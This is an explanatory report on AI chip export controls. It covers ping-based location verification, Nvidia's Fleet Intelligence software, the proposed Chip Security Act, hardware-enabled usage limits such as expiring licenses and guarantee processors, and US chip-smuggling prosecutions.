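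Sellers can inspect too, but they need the customer's consent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that his company was investigating Megaspeed over possible smuggling. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

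After a sale, a company like Nvidia can do little except refuse to sell the buyer more chips. BIS has more leverage because it can make inspections a condition of the license and add a buyer that refuses them to the Entity List.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

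Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark server. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is across the strait in Singapore. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there by fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a reply as slow as 10 milliseconds would rule Guangzhou out.

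The real distance is nearly always shorter than the maximum, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip and network equipment take time to process the message. These delays cannot make a chip look closer than it is.

A slow reply proves little. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in China, or from one in the next building with a congested connection or an indirect network route. The owner can also delay the reply deliberately. The test can only confirm that a chip is near a landmark, so it works best if the owner has to produce a fast reply and explain any failure. Repeating the test helps because one fast reply is enough to confirm that the chip is nearby.

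Ping times give only a rough location. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. That accuracy requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, and so a landmark server very close to the chip. Ruling out China is harder for chips near its border. A chip in Hanoi, roughly 130 km from the border, would have to answer a server in the city within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that it is not in China.

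Satellite positioning is far more precise than methods based on timing. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 meters, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers is accurate to within 50 to 500 meters, but it would typically require adding an antenna to the chip and is also easy to manipulate. Timing is harder to fake, and the rough location it gives is usually enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

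Some timing schemes convert delays into distances using typical internet speeds. A private fiber line carries signals faster than usual, so an owner who has one can make a distant chip seem closer. A verifier can prevent this by assuming that every signal travels at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which radio links and some special fibers nearly reach. Under that assumption, a reply that arrives 2 milliseconds after the request shows only that the chip is within 300 km, because the signal has to travel there and back.

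### Protecting the key

The timing argument works only if the reply comes from the chip itself. If someone copied the secret key out of a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could use it to sign the reply. The landmark would receive a valid signature after 2 milliseconds and record the chip as being in Malaysia.

Smugglers have physical access to the chips and time to attack the hardware. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that this access could let them extract the keys that identify a chip. They propose recognizing each GPU by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests, so it is not yet a substitute for keys.

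Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. How well this protects the system depends on how much money and time each extraction takes. An H100-class chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so an attack that cost $500 per chip would be worthwhile, but one that took a specialist several weeks per chip probably would not. The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be.

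### Chips that cannot answer

A chip being shipped has no power or network connection, so nobody can ping it. This is a serious gap because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chips in warehouses, broken chips and chips on isolated networks cannot be pinged either.

A deadline could narrow the gap. If a buyer had to get its chips to respond to a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery, the registry would show a diverted shipment as a group of chips that had never responded. The chips would already be running elsewhere, but BIS could stop the next shipment to that buyer. Officials would need the registry to know which chips should have responded.

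Other methods track chips during shipping. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Companies have also sent employees to accompany chips from the factory to their destination, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse. Both methods are practical for a few suspicious shipments but not for millions of chips.

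### Cost, and why CSET prefers pings

Ping-based verification looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. With a million chips under supervision, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year. Transformer notes that a demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, so the system might not need new ones.

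These figures cover only the technology. Officials would also have to investigate the chips that don't respond. If 1 percent of a million chips stopped responding for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 cases to sort out, which could easily cost more than running the servers.

CSET compared pings with physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET had already ruled out the other methods, which included video, mail-in checks, inventory software and GPS. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all of them fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

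The result holds under many assumptions about costs and smuggling, but the scenarios do not test the assumptions they all share, and nobody has yet run a ping system against real smugglers. The comparison also leaves out the photographs, witnesses and court evidence that an inspection can produce, whereas a missed ping only gives BIS a reason to investigate.

CSET sees serious limitations in pings and would supplement them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald similarly would use pings continuously as a first check and add video checks or visits when something looks wrong. Feldgoise expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

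### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. The original bill covered chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill required chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location verification.

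The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The commerce secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require that every covered chip sent abroad has a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted it, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations and ping-based signals.

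It is not clear how much choice companies would have. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill and says companies could pick the method that suited them. Rehman reads the March text as leaving the decision to the Commerce Department.

The act's effect depends largely on that decision. If the department accepted a signed statement from the buyer, the act would add little to the end-use statements that sellers already collect. Faisal describes the current bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", but CSET found that inventory tools are not secure enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially allow any method that meets its four criteria, which for now means inspections or pings.

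Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections could follow a predictable schedule, which would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment. The bill does not require random inspections or short notice, but the commerce secretary could require both when writing the rules.

The act is one of the three export-control bills awaiting passage in the annual defense package. Senator Tim Scott cleared the bills in December, having not previously signaled support, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

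### The industry's objections

Chip companies have opposed the bill since 2025. In July of that year, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House committee for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Nvidia apparently told Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But researchers have demonstrated a basic version of location checking on H100s, and Nvidia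 has since decided to require its own location software for some customers. The bill also allows physical inspections, which have been used before.

The industry's argument about timing is stronger, because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary encryption key, so a firmware update would be enough. According to Transformer, one IAPS estimate was that the work could take as little as six months. But Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support the signed reports its own software relies on, so older chips might need a different program or more inspections.

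Another objection is that foreign customers will not trust chips that report their location. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and Nvidia replied that they contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. Supporters point out that a ping does not reveal the data a chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would not stop a company from adding one voluntarily.

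Some customers may still prefer Chinese chips for this reason. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that checks would increase American exports, because BIS could approve sales it would otherwise have to refuse. That is plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule now requires licenses because of the risk of diversion. It is less persuasive for allied countries, whose companies can already buy chips fairly freely and would take on a new duty for little benefit.

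Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The argument is correct, and better ping measurements would not show who is using a chip or for what. Remote use falls under the November rule's data center limits.

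### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia introduced its free Fleet Intelligence software in 2025. Data-center operators can use it to see their GPUs around the world on one screen, monitor their condition and verify their integrity cryptographically. Its use was optional at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to join a monitoring program as a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

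On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg called the wider compliance program a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

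Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is few compared with China's H20 orders alone. Operators who chose to install it are also unlikely to be smuggling chips.

The new requirement should reach a greater number of suspicious buyers, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. It also applies only to neoclouds, so a front company that claims to be building a data center for its own use would apparently escape it. And Nvidia would be checking its own customers, so it could lose revenue if it found a problem. A legal requirement would also cover AMD and other sellers, and BIS could penalize companies that ignored it.

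Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at the Illinois reseller International Computer Concepts, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help win approval for its sales in Malaysia, where it has a regional hub (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company said the November rule had added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

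## Building usage limits into the chip

A location check cannot show how an owner uses a chip, so some researchers want to build usage limits into the chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) or the parts around it. Most of these hardware-enabled mechanisms exist only as designs.

### Licenses that expire

An operating license is a small file that lets a chip do a set amount of work. Unlike an export license, it runs out, and the chip then stops until its owner supplies a new one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that needs only new firmware:

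1. The owner sends the chip's ID number to a regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator issues a license with that ID, a license number and an allowance, and signs it with a private cryptographic key.
3. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks the ID and confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the license number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and starts work.
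5. It counts its clock cycles, the ticks that pace its circuits, and stops when it has used up the allowance.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 typically runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the license in just under a week. The chip needs no network connection, so researchers call the method offline licensing.

Two keys must stay secret. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key could load firmware that doesn't check for a license. The public key on the chip doesn't need to be secret, but it must be impossible to replace.

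The chip also has to reject unsigned or outdated firmware, and Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already does. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Memory could be a problem, because each license may use up one permanent bit and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With weekly licenses, 100 bits would last about two years. Longer licenses would save memory but give smugglers more time.

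Firmware alone cannot stop someone with good equipment and physical access from bypassing a chip's usage limits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this attack may accept the altered firmware.

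Fraud may be an easier way around the limits. A front company that had deceived BIS once could keep requesting operating licenses and forward them to whoever had the chips. To prevent this, BIS would need a location check or an inspection before each renewal. Still, renewals would give BIS repeated chances to notice the fraud, whereas an export license gives it only one.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

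A stronger design would require newly designed chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would control an essential function, such as routing data, and block it unless the chip had a recent license. To use the chip without one, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them.

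Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari considers that budget tight once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against attackers who infer secrets from power use.

The main version stores only public keys on the chip, so an attacker has no secret to extract from it. But the regulator would need the private key constantly and could hardly keep it locked in a vault. With 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips and two licenses per circuit a day, it would have to sign about 23,000 licenses a second. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

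### Limits on linking chips

Large training runs depend on chips exchanging data, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit that exchange. In the "fixed set" design, which Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed in 2024, the manufacturer assigns each chip to a pod. Chips in the same pod communicate at full speed, but their connection to anything outside the pod is slow. In the other design, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and accepts only a limited number of them. A regulator can change that limit with a signed message. The chips' identity keys and the regulator's signing key must stay secret.

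Either design could stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips, which the limits in 3A090 cannot do, but both would probably need new chip hardware. The H100 can already encrypt data on its link to the server's main processor, but its faster chip-to-chip links would probably need encryption hardware too.

A few hacked chips could defeat the limit by acting as a bridge between pods. New training methods may also weaken the limit by reducing the need for communication. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for comments, would limit traffic outside a pod to 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, a pod could send an update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in about 17 minutes. The training sites for INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several continents, synchronized only every 38 minutes. Ansari cites such runs for models of up to 10 billion parameters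 and considers it unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest models. He found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing ordinary scientific computing.

### Signed records of a chip's work

A chip can also record its work, with officials enforcing the limits. In the simplest version, the chip counts its operations and signs the total with its own secret key, as it would sign a reply to a ping. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

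A chip's total usage does not show what it was training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would sample chips at random and ask for the transcript that explains each snapshot. Both sides would then rerun parts of the training on computers they trust, to check that the transcript produces those weights. A secret run would leave snapshots that no genuine transcript could explain. The inspectors would see only hashes, short codes computed from the weights and data, so the developer could keep both confidential.

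Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign evidence of which software the processor loaded. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using this feature to document how developers trained their models. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version did not cover jobs spread over several servers. Ansari described a similar limit in April 2026 but relied on a 2025 report. The owner can also run other software that leaves no record.

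Even a perfect chip usage record contains only technical facts. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that a chip can prove how much compute a model used but not whether the result was harmful.

### A processor that checks the rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and that officials be able to change the rules without new hardware.

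*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. If two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip, and the processors would combine their totals over encrypted links. They would then sign a statement that the training run stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact figure. In a stricter version, they would halt any run that reached the limit.

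The signing key must stay secret, so the case erases it if sensors detect tampering. The case can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months to keep the chip running, and whoever approves the updates controls the rules for using the chip.

Putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself would be the most secure option, but it needs new silicon. Petrie and Aarne also consider replacing a server's network card with a version that does the checking, or reprogramming processors already on the chip. Reprogramming needs only firmware, but the manufacturer would have to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne aim to add no more than 1 to 2 percent to costs in typical cases.

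Some rules depend on the user's intent, which no such processor can detect. A model that searches for software flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

### How mature the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. The deployable mechanisms are mostly administrative, such as export controls, cloud billing records and physical inspections. The mechanisms built into the chip rate lower:

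| Mechanism | New silicon? | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | Not for a basic version | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state | Intel sells licenses that unlock processor features |
| Thousands of off-switches | Yes | Requires R&D | A published design |
| Limit on linked chips | Probably | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment | Nothing on the chip |
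| Operation counts for regulators | Yes, for secure counters | Requires R&D | Debugging counters on the H100 |
| Weight snapshots and transcripts | No | Requires R&D | Early protocols |
| Signed workload records | No | Requires R&D | Commercial security features and early products |
| Guarantee processor | For the strongest version | Requires R&D | A prototype that measures power use |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Depends on the design | Speculative | Nothing |

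The flexHEG prototype in the table measures power use in detail and is far simpler than the sealed processor in the full design. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive devices with the highest US government security rating, but engineers would still have to adapt that protection to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat.

Some earlier proposals were more optimistic. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that current chips already had much of what was needed, and that leading firms could add adequate security in 18 months to four years. Petrie thought a firmware license could be ready within a year. These estimates are compatible with Ansari's ratings, because Petrie accepted that his license would be open to physical attack, and Ansari's lower rating for licenses assumes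 that the attacker is a state that has the chips. Shavit said from the start that his plan depended on unsolved problems, and Ansari found it still at the research stage three years later. Ansari rates Kulp and colleagues' expiring licenses well above their fixed sets.

A mechanism could be useful before it can resist every attack. Ansari notes that even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and he recommends hardware that lets inspectors see later whether someone has tampered with it. That approach suits a country that admits inspectors, but it would do little against a smuggler whose data center nobody can find.

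### Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

In the summer of 2025, as the US government reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over possible backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

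NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further and opposed ever adding backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a permanent flaw that customers could not control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) noted that software has a practical advantage because a company can patch it, but cannot patch a hard-coded backdoor.

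The argument is strong against a secret switch that responds to a remote command. With an expiring license, however, the buyer knows about the limit, and a hacker has no "off" command to send because the chip stops only when nobody renews its license. CNAS also argues that these mechanisms require neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and would apply them mainly to data-center chips. That would spare most of the medical scanners and cars that Nvidia mentions.

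But Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure does apply to the signing keys. If someone destroyed every copy, all the licensed chips would eventually stop working for good. Backups reduce that danger, but each one is another copy that someone could steal.

Nvidia has itself limited how customers use its chips. In 2021 it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. The episode weakens Nvidia's objection in principle but also shows how easily a software limit can fail. Reber's post contrasted kill switches with optional software that the user controls. That description no longer fits Nvidia's monitoring software, which the company plans to make mandatory for foreign neoclouds.

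Leaving such mechanisms out did not win China's trust. Its regulator suspected a chip of containing one even though no US law required it, and adding a real one would probably increase that distrust. Supporters propose publishing the designs and letting buyers inspect them, but buyers also need to know that the chip matches the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects adequately against tampering during design and manufacture.

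Some buyers might accept the mechanisms in exchange for access to chips. CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. That offer would appeal most to countries that cannot otherwise buy good chips.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed and the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authorization could obtain both halves and listen in.

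Each call included a block of data that identified the chip, so that police would know which key to request. The receiving phone checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not use the block to identify the chip. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the chip, few people bought it, and the plan had effectively been abandoned by 1996.

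Clipper is a weak technical comparison for an operating license. It gave the government a way to read private messages, while a license only lets a chip run. The government also had to store a secret for every Clipper chip, which Petrie's main design avoids. Blaze's attack let users escape government control but did not let outsiders listen to calls, so it is better evidence that people will get around usage limits than that hackers will take them over.

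The two cases are more alike commercially. Buyers did not want a product whose keys were held by a government, and they could get other encryption software for free. Buyers of the best AI chips have fewer alternatives today because chips can't be downloaded, but they will have more as Huawei and others improve.

### Who would control the licenses

Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political rather than technical. If the United States could remotely disable every chip it exported, it could threaten to shut down another country's data centers during a trade dispute. This concern is reasonable, since the United States has already used controls on chips and design software in negotiations with China.

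Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or building chips that can prove compliance but cannot enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found kill switches in four of the eight treaty proposals they reviewed. Both safeguards suit a treaty but not export controls, because the United States is unlikely to give China a veto over whether smuggled chips keep working. Year-long licenses would give honest buyers time to respond to a cutoff, but they would also let smugglers keep using their chips for the same period.

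Congress has been cautious so far. According to CSIS, a draft chip security bill would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process.

### Chips already sold

Usage limits built into new chips would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which puts the full delay at 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If growth in computing power slowed, the older chips would stay useful for longer. They could also keep running existing models once they were too slow to train the largest new ones.

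Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A firmware update could add basic licensing to some of them, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of warranties and future purchases. That would persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips from Nvidia, but not a smuggler whose chips are already running in China.

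## Detecting and prosecuting smuggling

Large-scale chip smuggling seems to have begun about a year after the first controls. In his *Written Testimony* for a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, when BIS tightened its limits. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024.

### The usual route

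*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds the same three steps in US prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. In the oldest case, the front company was Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida. Prosecutors have charged eleven people in the four cases, and two have pleaded guilty.

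CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes smuggling at two scales. In small operations, shell companies in several countries buy small batches of chips from resellers and re-export them. In large ones, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy directly from server makers or Nvidia, and send part of the order to China. A working cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data center to show visitors and a reason to order thousands of chips.

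Chinese sellers told reporters that they disguised shipments simply by labeling them as tea or toys. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that officials underestimate smuggling because they overlook how well such tactics work together. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS.

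### What exposes a diversion

Smugglers leave records in several countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. These amounts are tiny, but C4ADS could count only chips named in documents, so it would have missed a server declared as "computer parts".

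These chips are sold fairly openly in China because selling them is legal there. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs. Investigators could use a serial number visible in a photograph to trace a chip to its first buyer.

To convict someone, prosecutors also have to prove intent. US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, which can show that a server went to China but not that the seller knew it would. False labels, forged end-use statements and messages between the parties are better evidence of what the seller knew.

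### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the method. Straw buyers, who pose as the customer while purchasing for someone else, obtained the chips inside the United States, where the seller needs no export license. The network stored the chips in American warehouses, relabeled them with a made-up brand name, and exported them as generic computer parts with false information about their destination.

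Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Virginia IT company, who they allege helped stage sham inspections to mislead US officials about where the chips had gone.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's study of smuggling volumes, counts 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. Another smuggler charged $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 1,776 chips would be worth about $89 million, so the $160 million may include chips that never arrived.

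President Trump announced the same day that H200 sales to China would reopen. Exporting the chip without a license remained a crime, but the timing made it harder for prosecutors to present it as too dangerous to sell.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of the manufacturer, Super Micro. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

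Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed orders from a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, and worked with brokers who moved most of the servers to China. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that some servers traveled through Super Micro's offices in Taiwan. The same defendants are accused of showing inspectors whole warehouses of dummy servers. In 2025, Allen described a similar trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

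The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, all in April and May 2025. For its own estimate, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that press reports identify Company-1 as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. He calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. His figure is plausible, because Epoch AI puts the order at about 80,000 chips, which would need about 104 megawatts at roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Comparing the orders with the buyer's electricity supply could have exposed the problem before most of the servers shipped.

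BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI. Officials can stop sales on suspicion, but a criminal case takes much longer to build.

### Megaspeed: what is documented

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began examining it in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about the company on 17 November. As of 1 December, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings. The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia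 and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names.

Much of Megaspeed's known history comes from reporting by the *New York Times* and Bloomberg. Three weeks after BIS introduced its headquarters test in October 2023, ownership of Megaspeed passed from an executive's holding company to a newly registered Singapore company. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later, when it had no customers, and it ended the year with $33 million in assets. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, about 140 times the value of those assets. The Chinese company Alibaba had committed to be its main customer, and lenders had provided billions of dollars.

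In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-sell list. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily. According to its statement in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, the government had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a license.

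### Megaspeed: what is alleged

US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were in each place. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

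Even a complete count of the chips would settle only part of the case. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, sales to it after the October 2023 rule change would have needed a license even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. Investigators therefore have to establish both who owned the company and where the chips went. The Singapore registration matters more to the question of ownership.

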